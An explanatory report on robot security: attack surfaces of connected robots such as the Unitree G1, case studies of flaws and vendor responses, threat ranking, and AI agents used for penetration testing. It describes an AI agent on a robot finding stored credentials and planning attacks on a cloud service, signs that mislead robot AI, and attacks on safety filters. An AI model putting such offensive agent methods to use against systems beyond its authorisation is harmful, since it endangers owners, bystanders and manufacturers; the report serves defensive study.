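# Robot security: assessing AI-enabled attacks, handling reported flaws and designing safer robots

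## How a connected robot works and where it can be attacked

Robot security means stopping people from making a robot do what its owner or manufacturer did not permit. Much of it is ordinary computer security, because a modern robot contains several computers, often runs Linux, and uses the same radio links as a laptop. But someone who takes over a mobile robot can run it into a person as well as copy its files. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of remotely operated robot dogs, Sabouri (2026) calculates that a 50 kg machine moving at 3 metres per second carries about 225 joules, roughly what a 15 kg weight gains in a fall of 1.5 metres.

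A weakness that allows this is a vulnerability, or flaw. Six other terms come up often, and one set of tests provides an example of each. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues tested a Hookii robot lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk) and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security products, and one member works for IOActive, a US firm that sells security testing. Both companies gain when robots look insecure, and they produced much of the evidence in this field.

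| Term | Meaning | Example from the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checking who is asking | The HOBOT cleaner had none: any device in Bluetooth range could connect and run its motors. |
| Authorisation | Checking what that person or device is allowed to do | Hypershell's server answered any logged-in user's queries about anyone's exoskeleton. |
| Firmware | The software stored on the robot that runs its hardware | Firmware on the exoskeleton's main board communicates with its two motor controllers. |
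| Over-the-air update | New firmware sent to the robot by radio or internet | The HOBOT cleaner accepted firmware data without checking that the manufacturer had produced it. |
| Root access | Full control of a computer's operating system | An open debugging service on the Hookii mower gave root access to anyone on its network. |
| Fleet | All robots of one make that share software, credentials or a cloud service | Every Hookii mower carried the same login, which led the testers to 267 connected robots. |

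### From the phone to the motors

Suppose the owner of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, presses "forward" in the phone app. Unitree, the Chinese manufacturer, describes the route this command takes in its developer documentation. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart for Alias Robotics and traced much of the same route in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*.

The app first contacts Unitree's servers, which record which user owns each robot. An attacker who controls the phone can do whatever the app can do. Even without the phone, an attacker can download the app and study it. HOBOT's app, for example, contained the credentials for its cloud platform and enough code to reconstruct the robot's Bluetooth commands.

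A phone usually communicates with a robot through a message broker, a cloud server that passes messages between robots, apps and the manufacturer, often using a protocol called MQTT. Each robot subscribes to named channels and receives whatever anyone with publishing rights sends there. The Hookii mower's broker carried the commands themselves, so anyone with administrator rights on that server could command any mower in the fleet. The G1's broker instead handles fault reports, updates and the setup of a direct link between phone and robot. The "forward" command then travels over that link by WebRTC, a standard for live video and data. An attacker who controlled the G1's broker might therefore be able to tamper with the updates of every connected robot, depending on whether the robots verify what they install.

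The robot also sends data to the cloud. Unitree's documentation says the connection starts only after the user authorises it and collects operating data "not involving privacy", but Mayoral-Vilches recorded persistent connections to outside servers without explicit consent. In a shorter paper on the same robot in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report that a ten-minute capture contained battery readings, joint temperatures and torques, and the state of the robot's programs, sent every 300 seconds. They suspected that the robot could also send sound and video, but could not confirm it. They also found that the G1's WebRTC software did not check the server's certificate, the file that proves its identity, so an attacker on the network path could pose as the manufacturer.

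A new robot has no Wi-Fi password, so the app sends one over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio that many robots use for setup, without going through the cloud. On the G1, the program that received the network name and password did not check them for hidden instructions, and it ran with root access. Every unit also used the same encryption key, so encryption did not prevent an attack. Anyone within Bluetooth range could therefore take full control of the robot, and the flaw also affected four other Unitree models. Sabouri notes that such an attack is wormable, meaning it can spread from one robot to the next without human action, because each compromised robot has its own Bluetooth radio. Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot uses a separate cryptographic key for each machine, so a key stolen from one does not work on the others.

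The G1's education version has two computers. One runs Unitree's motion program and is closed to customers, and the other is for developers. Mayoral-Vilches and two co-authors counted 26 background programs under a single supervising program, covering walking, balance, speech, updates and radio links. An attacker with root access to a computer can stop or replace the programs that run on it. Attackers could also get in physically, through debugging connectors behind the chest cover. The Bluetooth flaw bypassed all of the G1's protections, although Mayoral-Vilches judged its security design to be probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot. That design includes encrypted configuration files and passwords that change at every start.

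These programs exchange messages through software called middleware. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven machines, describes it as the layer that coordinates perception, planning, control and outside interfaces. The usual choice is ROS 2, open-source software that normally relies on a standard called DDS. For example, a camera program publishes images on a topic, and any program that needs them subscribes to it. The G1 sent its DDS messages unencrypted, so an eavesdropper on the same local network segment could collect sound, video and laser scans. Its version of ROS 2 had also been out of support since May 2023. ROS 2 offers optional encryption and access control, but *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that these protect a message once it enters the system and cannot establish that the sensor reading inside it was true.

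Commands also move through the middleware. A student project page from Carnegie Mellon University describes a ROS 2 bridge for the G1 with two levels of control. High-level commands set a walking speed and leave the stepping to Unitree's software. Low-level commands go straight to individual joints and work only if a developer enables them when building the program. An attacker who forged speed commands could steer the robot into someone, and one who forged joint commands could also make it fall.

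The last components are the motor controllers, small boards that turn a target position or force into electric current. In the Hypershell exoskeleton, the main board communicates with two of them over a CAN bus, a wiring standard from cars that has no built-in check on who sent a message. An attacker rarely needs to touch these wires, because a controller will act on a bad command that arrives through the normal channel. Legged robots are also vulnerable to delays. Their software adjusts their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and Sabouri warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a robot dog miss a step on stairs. This risk applies mainly when part of the control loop runs outside the robot. A robot that balances using an onboard computer should be less exposed to a slow radio link.

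### Safety and security

Safety usually means preventing accidents, and security means preventing deliberate misuse. Mayoral-Vilches's *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) instead defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the robot, and security as protecting the robot from its surroundings. It also criticizes manufacturers and standards for focusing mainly on safety. As *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) explains, safety engineers often define a range of uncertain conditions and design for the worst case within it. Security requires different engineering because an attacker can deliberately look for a case outside that range.

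A checksum is a short number calculated from a file. It works well for detecting accidental corruption, because the number no longer matches the damaged file. But someone who deliberately edits the file can also calculate a new checksum, so secure systems use digital signatures, which require a secret key to produce. Hypershell protected its firmware updates with a checksum alone, as did Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of industrial arms, with the file that held its arms' safety settings.

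Those settings governed safety functions, which prevent injury, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. Universal Robots' arms work beside people without a cage, and the company that installs one sets limits on force and speed and draws virtual walls that the arm must not cross. In IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017), the researcher Lucas Apa combined six flaws, including control services without authentication and a memory error that led to root access. He could then replace the settings file over the network, change the limits, and disable the virtual walls and emergency buttons. The demonstration ran the control program from a real arm on the manufacturer's simulator, so it shows that the software would accept the changes, but not whether separate stop wiring on a physical arm would still have cut the power. Universal Robots' spokesman replied, in Fortune's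 *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017), that its products "undergo rigorous safety certification", which is a reasonable answer about accidents but doesn't explain why a stranger on the network could rewrite the settings.

A safety function can also fail without any break-in. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied safety filters, programs that sit between a robot's planner and its motors and alter any movement that would bring it too close to an obstacle. The filter scores the danger and chooses the movement closest to the planned one that keeps the score within bounds or lowers it fast enough. It checks only the present moment, so it can avoid one obstacle by moving the robot into a position from which no safe movement remains. The researchers wrote a tool that searches for a harmless-looking extra errand that will trap the robot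 this way when it returns to its original task. The tool found successful attacks on all seven filter designs they tested, and made a real G1 collide. Authentication and authorisation would not have stopped this, because the attacker is a legitimate user making a permitted request. The attack assumes that the robot accepts new errands partway through a job.

### The 2017 tests and the manufacturers' answers

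Most of these weaknesses were already public in 2017, when *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (Cerrudo and Apa, 2017) reported nearly 50 flaws in robots from six manufacturers. IOActive now puts the number of robots at over a dozen. The report names eleven models, including SoftBank's humanoids NAO and Pepper and Universal Robots' arms, plus control software from the Japanese company Asratec that several other robots used. Cerrudo and Apa did not have all the physical robots, so they mostly examined apps, firmware and operating systems, and they said this was not a deep audit. Many of the flaws were elementary: services that accepted commands without a password, default passwords that owners could not change, and software installation without a permission check. The researchers attributed the flaws partly to research prototypes being turned into products without added security.

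A year later IOActive (2018) demonstrated ransomware, software that disables a system until the victim pays, on a NAO, which ran the same operating system as Pepper. The program changed the robot's behaviour and blocked its factory reset. Robots store little that an owner would pay to recover, so the scheme relied on lost working time. IOActive's *Robots Want Bitcoins Too* reports that when the researchers' own robot broke down during the project, they had to ship it to the United States and wait a couple of weeks for its return, so paying a ransom might well have been cheaper. However, the attacker had to be on the robot's Wi-Fi network, according to GantNews' *Ransomware experiment shows the dangers of hacking robots* (2018).

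IOActive had warned all six manufacturers in January 2017. By March four had replied, according to SecurityWeek's *Robots Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, and only SoftBank had promised fixes, but it gave no date. In August VOA's *Researchers: Robot Makers Slow to Address Danger Risk*, a Reuters story, reported that Rethink Robotics, which made the industrial robots Baxter and Sawyer, said it had fixed all but two issues. Asratec said the flaws concerned sample programs for hobbyists, and Robotis declined to comment. Apa believed that the five manufacturers other than Rethink had fixed nothing.

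Two of those five disagreed. In ITPro's *Researchers warn against 'hackable' robots*, SoftBank said that it had known of the flaws before the March report and had since fixed them. UBTech called IOActive's video of its Alpha 2 robot stabbing with a screwdriver "sensationalistic" and said it had dealt with the concerns that did not restrict developers. SoftBank's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2018 ransomware, which used a flaw that IOActive said it had reported in January 2017. IOActive said it still knew of no fix. IOActive's own account has also become more critical over time. Its 2026 retrospective says that two manufacturers promised fixes and never delivered them. It does not mention Rethink's patches, although IOActive wrote in August 2017 that Rethink appeared to have fixed the major problems in its robots. *Rogue Robots*, a separate study of industrial robots, credits ABB, a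 manufacturer outside this group, with welcoming the study's suggestions and starting work on a response at once.

One reason for the slow response may have been a belief that few people could attack a robot. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes the conventional wisdom that an attacker needed deep knowledge of ROS, embedded computers and the physics of moving machines. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues call the same assumption implicit, so it is hard to say how many manufacturers held it. The 2017 work supports it only in part. Apa had to build part of the Universal Robots attack by hand after automatic tools failed, which few people could have done. Sending a command to a service that requires no password took far less skill, even before AI agents began doing the specialist work.

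## Deciding which attackers and which harms to plan for

Once an attack needs little skill, an owner can no longer dismiss it as something few people could carry out. But nobody can defend a robot against everything, so security engineers use threat modelling to decide what to plan for. They list what needs protection, where someone could get in, who might try, and what harm could follow. They then join entries from these four lists into attack paths and rank them. For example, the entry point "Bluetooth" becomes part of the path "a visitor takes over a robot by Bluetooth and runs it into a worker", which an owner can rank and try to block.

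Planners usually rank attacks by combining how likely each one is with how bad the result would be. Likelihood is hard to estimate for robots because few attacks have been recorded. Planners can instead consider how close the attacker must be, whether they need a login, how much they must know, and whether anyone has made the attack work on a real machine. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robots that run on foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data), sorts attacks by how much of the target the attacker can see, from nothing to its full internal workings. Far more people can attempt an attack that doesn't require seeing those internal workings.

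Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) did this numerically in *SoK*, a separate survey with the same short title. They divided a humanoid and its surroundings into seven layers, from hardware to interaction with people, and set 39 known attacks against 35 defences in a grid weighted by risk. The robots scored between 39.9% and 79.5% for security maturity. They tested the scoring with Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show that a score does not depend on one weight, but not that the weights match what attackers actually do.

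Mayoral-Vilches makes the related complaint that most of the 89 studies behind the seven-layer model describe isolated tricks, such as blinding a camera or confusing a gyroscope with sound, and few describe the takeover of a complete robot. Mayoral-Vilches argues that hands-on testing finds flaws that no abstract model would predict. Alias Robotics sells that kind of testing, but the encryption key that every G1 shared is a fair example of such a flaw.

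### Ranking the attacks on a warehouse humanoid

Suppose a warehouse has 20 humanoid robots that carry boxes alongside staff and share the design of Unitree's G1. The G1 is a convenient example because researchers have published many of its flaws.

The first priority is protecting the people who work near the robots. The next priorities are the warehouse's ability to keep shipping, the video and maps the robots collect, and the company network they connect to. CIIRC, a research institute at the Czech Technical University, points out in *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots* that even motor and position readings can be sensitive, because over time they reveal a building's layout and routines.

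Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, sets different priorities in *Hacking Embodied AI*. It rates operational disruption, loss of trade secrets and financial fraud as high risks, and brand damage and legal trouble as medium ones. It doesn't rate injury separately, mentioning it only as a possible trigger for an investigation. This ranking may suit a finance director, but it is an odd one for robots, which can injure people by knocking them over.

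The entry points lie along the route from phone to motors: the app, the cloud service, Bluetooth setup, the local network and the connectors inside the chest. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels. A newer attack on the G1 partly supports this. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate ways to gain root access, one of which starts over Bluetooth. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the researcher Olivier Laflamme found that the robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby. The attacker had to be within radio range, but part of the weakness was in a Unitree cloud service, which would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned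 the robot.

The attackers could include a visitor, a former employee, a criminal gang that already has access to the office network, or another Unitree customer. The manufacturer could also be an attacker, because it receives the robots' data and controls their updates. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that Chinese law could give the state access to data on Unitree's servers. A worker who is allowed to give the robot errands could be an attacker too, since Bao and colleagues caused a collision with a permitted request.

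Joining the lists gives a ranking like this one:

| Rank | Attack path | What the attacker needs | Worst plausible harm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone nearby gains root access over Bluetooth, and the attack spreads between robots | Radio range and, in Laflamme's version, a Unitree account | Injury; all 20 robots out of service | Worked on real G1s; Laflamme tested the spread on two robots in one room |
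| 2 | An intruder takes over robots through the manufacturer's cloud service | Access to a central server | Injury or stoppage at many sites at once | Researchers found remote access of this sort in Unitree's older Go1 robot dog, not in the G1 |
| 3 | An intruder on the warehouse network reads or forges the robots' messages | A foothold on the same network segment | Stolen video and maps; dangerous movements | The G1 sent these messages unencrypted |
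| 4 | The robots send the manufacturer more than the owner agreed to | Nothing, because the robots send data by default | Loss of confidential information | Captured for status data, unconfirmed for sound and video |
| 5 | A hijacked robot runs an AI agent that attacks the company's other computers | Root access to one robot | Theft or ransom of company data | An agent ran on a G1 and listed targets but broke into nothing |
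| 6 | A printed sign misleads the robot's AI | A place in the camera's view | A wrong or dangerous movement | Shown on other AI-driven machines |

The order is a judgement for this warehouse, and another owner could reasonably change it. An attack through the cloud could reach far more robots than one over Bluetooth, but it comes second here because the published tests of the G1 stopped before carrying one out. The Go1 shows that the danger is real. Recorded Future describes an undocumented backdoor (hidden access) in that robot, and an exposed web service that could let strangers locate the machines and watch their camera feeds. If the owner had not changed the default password, a stranger could also take full control.

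New evidence should also change the order. Unitree released firmware on 1 September 2026 that reportedly blocks Laflamme's attack, so the risk from Bluetooth would fall once someone confirms that the fix works and the owner installs it.

A munitions factory might worry most about leaked data, but an attack on its robots could also halt production. Recorded Future imagines a factory that buys 100 foreign humanoids, which start sending pictures and sound abroad within seconds. Later, someone within Bluetooth range orders one robot into a restricted area, and every robot within ten metres receives the same command. The factory withdraws all 100, and output stops for weeks. No one has confirmed that the robots send as much data as the scenario assumes. The risk of downtime still seems real, because an owner who cannot tell which robots an attacker controls may have to stop all of them.

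### Three ways AI enters

AI can help a person find and exploit flaws, which makes every path in the table more likely. The AI inside the robot can also be the target, which adds entry points. And an attacker who gains root access can do more harm by running an AI agent on the robot (a language model that plans and carries out steps with software tools). An owner who treats these as a single "AI threat" will probably choose the wrong defence. For example, filtering what the robot's AI reads from signs won't stop a person who uses AI to find a missing password check.

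Broad evidence already shows that AI helps people find flaws. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures of CVEs, the public catalogue entries for vulnerabilities, doubled in 2026. Half of the flaws that AI discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when researchers simply pointed them at the code. These figures cover software in general and measure discovery. Many of the people looking for flaws are defenders, so a doubling of disclosures does not mean that attacks doubled. Alias Robotics has used the same methods to test consumer robots.

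An attacker may be able to manipulate a robot's AI without breaking into its software. Recorded Future cites experiments in which text placed in the surroundings steered self-driving, drone-landing and tracking systems whose software remained intact. But the programs around an AI model can also have ordinary flaws. The OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) records one in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-AI platform. Its model server lacked authentication, so anyone who could reach the server could run code there, and a better-trained model would not have prevented this. No patch was available when the OECD's monitor listed the flaw in April 2026.

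### What the Unitree G1 sent, and what an AI agent did on it

The two 2025 Alias Robotics studies of the G1 provide the evidence for robots hosting an attacking agent. They are also the main public source on what a humanoid sends to its manufacturer.

The robot encrypted its traffic, so on 9 September 2025 the researchers recorded data as the robot's programs handed it over for encryption. Within five seconds of starting up, two programs had connected to two outside servers. The robot then sent status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. Each report included battery and joint readings, which movement, speech, perception and update services were switched on, and how much of the robot's processor, memory and disk was in use. Interrupted connections came back within seconds. If someone stopped a telemetry program, the robot's supervising program restarted it.

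Mayoral-Vilches gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, but a total of only 187,378 bytes over the ten minutes. At that rate, the total would be about 77 million bytes, roughly 400 times the stated figure. The rate may be a momentary connection speed rather than an average. The difference affects the most serious accusation, because compressed video could be sent at a megabit per second but would not fit in 187 kilobytes over ten minutes. Even the lower total is more than ten times what three status reports would need, so the robot was presumably sending something else as well.

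The G1 carried Amazon software for streaming video to the cloud, so it could probably send more than status data. The longer report lists sound and images among the data that the robot transmitted, but the shorter paper could not confirm this from the same capture. Recorded Future nevertheless repeats the stronger claim in a caption as a research finding. CIIRC is more careful, noting that the public evidence rests mainly on these two studies and that nobody has reproduced them at scale across firmware versions. An owner can therefore assume that a G1 with similar firmware sends out status data, but would have to record the robot's traffic to find out whether it also sends sound and video.

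For the other half of the work, the researchers installed CAI (Cybersecurity AI), the open-source security-testing agent that Alias Robotics makes, on the G1's own processor. They aimed it at Unitree's cloud service, and it worked through four phases:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent listed the robot's live network connections and identified the services for telemetry, updates, conversation and video.
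2. **Looking for weaknesses.** It found that any program on the robot could read a private key used for logging in to the message broker. It also found a program that did not check whether it was talking to the real server.
3. **Trying to connect.** The broker refused the agent's attempt to connect without credentials, and the conversation server dropped its connection. The researchers prepared a login with the key but did not go through with it, for ethical reasons.
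4. **Planning.** The agent drew up a list of possible attacks, including false telemetry, hijacked video and tampered updates. The researchers carried out none of these against Unitree's service.

The researchers showed that an agent can run on a humanoid, find credentials stored there and work out where they might be useful. They did not show that the key would have opened Unitree's broker, or that the broker would have let someone using one robot's login affect another robot. Mayoral-Vilches also writes that the agent showed "lateral movement potential", meaning an ability to move on to other machines, but names no machine that it entered. The researchers already controlled the robot, so the test provides little evidence of how an attacker would first take it over. An attacker could have used the Bluetooth flaw for that step.

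The longer report goes well beyond these results when it declares that "the age of autonomous robotic cyber warfare has arrived" and that only AI agents can defend against AI agents. Alias Robotics makes defensive agents of this kind, and in the company's own test an ordinary login requirement stopped the attacker. For the warehouse, the greater worry is an agent aimed at the office network, where a robot may be a trusted device behind the firewall. Such agents often depend on a language model on a remote server, so strictly limiting the robot's internet access might stop one, though a small enough model could run on the robot itself.

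### Counting published flaws

A public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software opened on 2 December 2026. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, runs it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Out of | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 1,134 assessed records of all types | 897 | 79.1% |
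| An attacker can use it over a network with no login and no action by the user | 255 robot records | 167 | 65.5% |
| There is confirmed evidence of a fix | 255 robot records | 127 | 49.8% |
| It could have serious effects on physical safety | 255 robot records | 81 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware, which suggests ranking radio links, networks and cloud accounts above the connectors inside the chest. More than three quarters of the assessed records concern drones, AI software and other products, so the 65.5% is a better guide for a robot owner than the 79.1%. The figure for safety effects is the group's judgement of what could happen, and the group stresses that it is not a count of proven attacks.

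The other 128 robot records lack confirmed evidence of a fix, but some of those flaws may no longer exist. A manufacturer can repair a cloud service without telling anyone, or release firmware that no outsider tests. In the G1's case, Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and the September firmware reportedly blocks the rest of the attack. But Laflamme has not checked that firmware, and The Hacker News also described the fixed versions as unverified. A cautious database could list the fix for such a flaw as unconfirmed even if every robot is now safe from it. A database can also list a flaw as fixed while some robots remain vulnerable because their owners never installed the fix.

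For AI software, 90% of flaws had a confirmed fix. Part of the gap may arise because much AI software is open source, so anyone can see the corrected code, while robot firmware is usually closed. The figures alone therefore don't show that robot manufacturers fix only half as many flaws.

Which flaws get published also depends on which robots researchers choose to examine. In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Mayoral-Vilches explains that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A long list of Unitree flaws therefore does not show that its robots are less secure than an expensive humanoid that outsiders have not been able to buy. Researchers also favor familiar parts of the robot. Bao and colleagues found that earlier work on humanoids covered Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, internal messages and privacy, but paid little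 attention to humanoid-specific control software.

Even the total number of robot vulnerabilities depends on which catalogue is used. Alias Robotics built an earlier one, and *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) argued that existing databases held too little information about robots and were biased. Mayoral-Vilches says that researchers had classified more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities by 2020, about four times the number of robot records in the 2026 analysis. The number of flaws has surely not fallen by three quarters since then, so the two counts must use different rules for what to include.

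The new database also has a commercial connection. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that VicOne, which sells robot security products, helped to build it. According to the group's own description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise its Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne benefits if the safety judgements lean towards overstating the danger, and those are the hardest figures to check. The connection does not make the counts wrong, and others can check them because the database is open.

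### Demonstrations and known attacks

Known criminal attacks on robots are much rarer than published flaws. Surve and colleagues, quoted by Mayoral-Vilches, had found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid by 2025. The clearest case is from 2024, when someone took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums and used them to broadcast obscenities and racial slurs. At DEF CON that year, Giese and Luedtke demonstrated that an attacker could hijack Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones. Recorded Future treats the vacuum incident as an early sign of worse to come but does not say how the intruder got in, so the intruder may have used a different method.

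Demonstrations have gone much further than this. At GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, researchers hijacked robots by voice and by short-range radio, then passed the attack to nearby robots, including some that were not in use. Another researcher, tokay0, found that a digital certificate taken from one Shark vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those vacuums sent the type of reply linked to the command feature. These counts show how many vacuums may have been exposed. tokay0 tested actual control on only two vacuums, both of which tokay0 had bought, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

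The gap may exist because criminals have easier ways to make money than hijacking a robot, and because few humanoids are at work yet. Some attacks may also go unnoticed, since an owner could easily mistake a tampered robot for a faulty one. Recorded Future considers it "almost certain" that a major incident involving AI-driven machines will occur within a decade. It gives no calculation, and it sells services to companies worried about such threats, but the forecast is plausible if robots spread as quickly as it expects.

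Some owners have less reason to wait for a criminal case before planning for attacks. People may attack a police robot to embarrass or spy on the police, even if they can't make money from it. Nottinghamshire police in the United Kingdom, for example, have tested a Unitree Go2 robot dog, one of the models with the 2025 Bluetooth flaw. Andreas Makris, who helped find the flaw, told IEEE RAS that the researchers tried to warn the force before publishing but received no answer.

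Officials' warnings in autumn 2026 concerned computer systems in general. In early December the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries" that posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it saw no immediate and widespread danger. Modern Robotics & A.I. covered that warning alongside the robot flaws, and the two are easy to confuse. The warning is good evidence that AI can find weaknesses people had missed, but not that anyone is attacking robots. It gives manufacturers a reason to make encryption replaceable in machines that may work for many years, though better encryption would have done little to protect a G1 that accepted setup messages from anyone in range.

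## Testing a robot for flaws with AI agents

A ranking of attacks is partly guesswork until someone tries them on a real robot. In a security assessment, or penetration test, authorized testers attack a robot to find its flaws before anyone else does. Specialists used to do most of this by hand, with separate tools for radio links, files and servers. An AI agent can now run many of those tools, read the results and choose what to try next.

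### The steps of an assessment

Before testing a connected robot, testers need permission from more than its owner. The owner can usually let them attack the robot itself, but the cloud service belongs to the manufacturer, and the other robots on it belong to other customers. The testers therefore need to agree in writing which machines and accounts they may touch and when they must stop. An agent's software needs to enforce the same limits, because the agent may use a login it finds on the robot to access the manufacturer's server. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Somma, Großpointner and colleagues, 2026) describes one such limit. Its agents work in either a scanning mode or an exploitation mode, each with its own permitted actions, and a person switches between the two.

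Next, the testers list every way into the robot. The Robot Security Framework, a method that Mayoral-Vilches and others published in 2018, sorts these into physical, network, firmware and application layers. In their paper of March 2026 on the Hookii mower, the Hypershell exoskeleton and the HOBOT window cleaner, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported weaknesses in all four:

| Layer | What a tester examines | Example from these three robots |
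|---|---|---|
| Physical | Connectors and debugging ports | The HOBOT window cleaner's chip probably had an unlocked debugging port, but nobody checked. |
| Network | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile data and the messages they carry | The Hookii mower had its own mobile data link, which bypassed the owner's home network. |
| Firmware | The operating system, built-in programs and updates | The mower ran an outdated system program with a publicly known flaw. |
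| Application | The phone app, user accounts and cloud services | Files from Hypershell's app contained logins for the company's databases and email. |

The agent then guesses where a flaw might be and works out how to test the guess. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) at Arizona State University describe doing this with the firmware of real embedded devices. They first asked the agent which open-source projects the firmware probably contained. The agent looked up known flaws in those projects and checked whether the firmware still had them, since manufacturers often ship an old copy and never update it. It also searched the projects' public source code for unknown flaws, then checked whether the device could ever run the faulty code. When the team skipped these steps and just asked for vulnerabilities, the agent mostly produced guesses that were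 hard to confirm and often wrong.

Even with a good procedure, many suspected flaws turn out not to exist, so testers have to confirm each one on running software or a real device. In one firmware image, the agent found blank encryption keys for Bluetooth and reported broken encryption. Its human operator insisted on a test. The captured radio traffic showed that the device never ran that code and did not encrypt the traffic at all, so the agent withdrew its finding. An unencrypted link might be a problem of its own, but the fix differs from the one for blank keys.

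Confirming a flaw is also the step where an agent most often needs physical help from a person. To check the Bluetooth traffic, the agent asked the researchers to buy a radio sniffer, recommended particular models, and needed someone to handle the devices while it installed software on them. Testing a robot adds a safety problem, because confirming a motor flaw means making the motor move. Someone has to secure the robot, keep people away from it, and have a way to cut the power that doesn't depend on the software being tested.

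Finally, the testers judge what an attacker could do with each flaw. This takes knowledge of how people use the robot, and sometimes of the law. CAI, Alias Robotics' agent, tried 18 likely web addresses on HOBOT's cloud platform, looking for functions that let users see, export or delete their data or manage their consent. None of the addresses existed, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues listed this as a high-severity failure to provide rights under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. But the missing addresses don't prove a violation, because a company can also handle such requests by email, and a lawyer would have asked HOBOT whether it did.

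### Thirty-eight flaws in three robots

The tests of these three robots followed roughly this order, although the agent did more of the work than in a traditional assessment. CAI received only each product's name. It looked for network and radio interfaces, tested them for weaknesses, wrote attacks where it could, and helped to assess what the successful ones would allow. A human operator supervised it. The researchers then rated the flaws themselves using CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 score for a vulnerability's severity:

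| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii mower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All three | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 38 |

Through the mower's open debugging service, the agent found the login that all Hookii mowers shared. It used this login to connect to the company's message broker, where the administrator account still had its default password. From there the agent counted 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The paper does not describe moving anyone else's mower.

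An attacker with this access could also learn a lot about the owners. The mower sent its position every 30 seconds without encryption, and the test machine had stored 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the property. According to the broker's records, an outside client had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The researchers did not identify the client, so it could have been a customer, a contractor or an intruder.

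Any device in Bluetooth range could connect to the exoskeleton and send it commands, including ones to the motors that move the wearer's legs. The testers also found a working login for Hypershell's support mailbox, which they estimated held 3,300 messages, some with account recovery codes. They downloaded the 20 most recent messages. They also found logins for the company's main databases but did not try them. The paper describes contacting the manufacturers only after the tests and mentions no permission to open the mailbox. Most commercial testers would want that permission in writing. Hypershell later replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

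On HOBOT's window cleaner, the testers confirmed 16 Bluetooth commands, including movement and a factory reset. They sent its update service only harmless test data and did not install altered firmware. They warn that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot clings to a window. This follows from the motor commands they sent, but they do not report a robot falling.

### What the totals and times measure

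Both headline numbers, 38 flaws and about 7 hours, need qualification. A stricter count of the flaws would come to about 30. The paper marks two exoskeleton flaws as unconfirmed, because the team found them by reading code and never made an attack work. A leak of another company's data on HOBOT's cloud platform appeared only once. The team inferred the unlocked debugging port from the chip maker's usual settings. Two further entries are complaints about privacy law, another is that HOBOT did not disguise its app's code, and two of the mower's nine flaws describe the same unencrypted connection. Even 30 flaws would be a terrible result for three products, and the worst flaws are among those the researchers confirmed.

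Later accounts have been less accurate. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), another Alias Robotics paper, attributes all 38 flaws to the mower. IOActive writes that an attacker could run all 177 of the exoskeleton's Bluetooth commands from up to 70 metres away. In the original paper, the 70-metre figure comes from the data sheet for the window cleaner's radio module. The team counted the 177 commands in the exoskeleton's app code but did not test each one.

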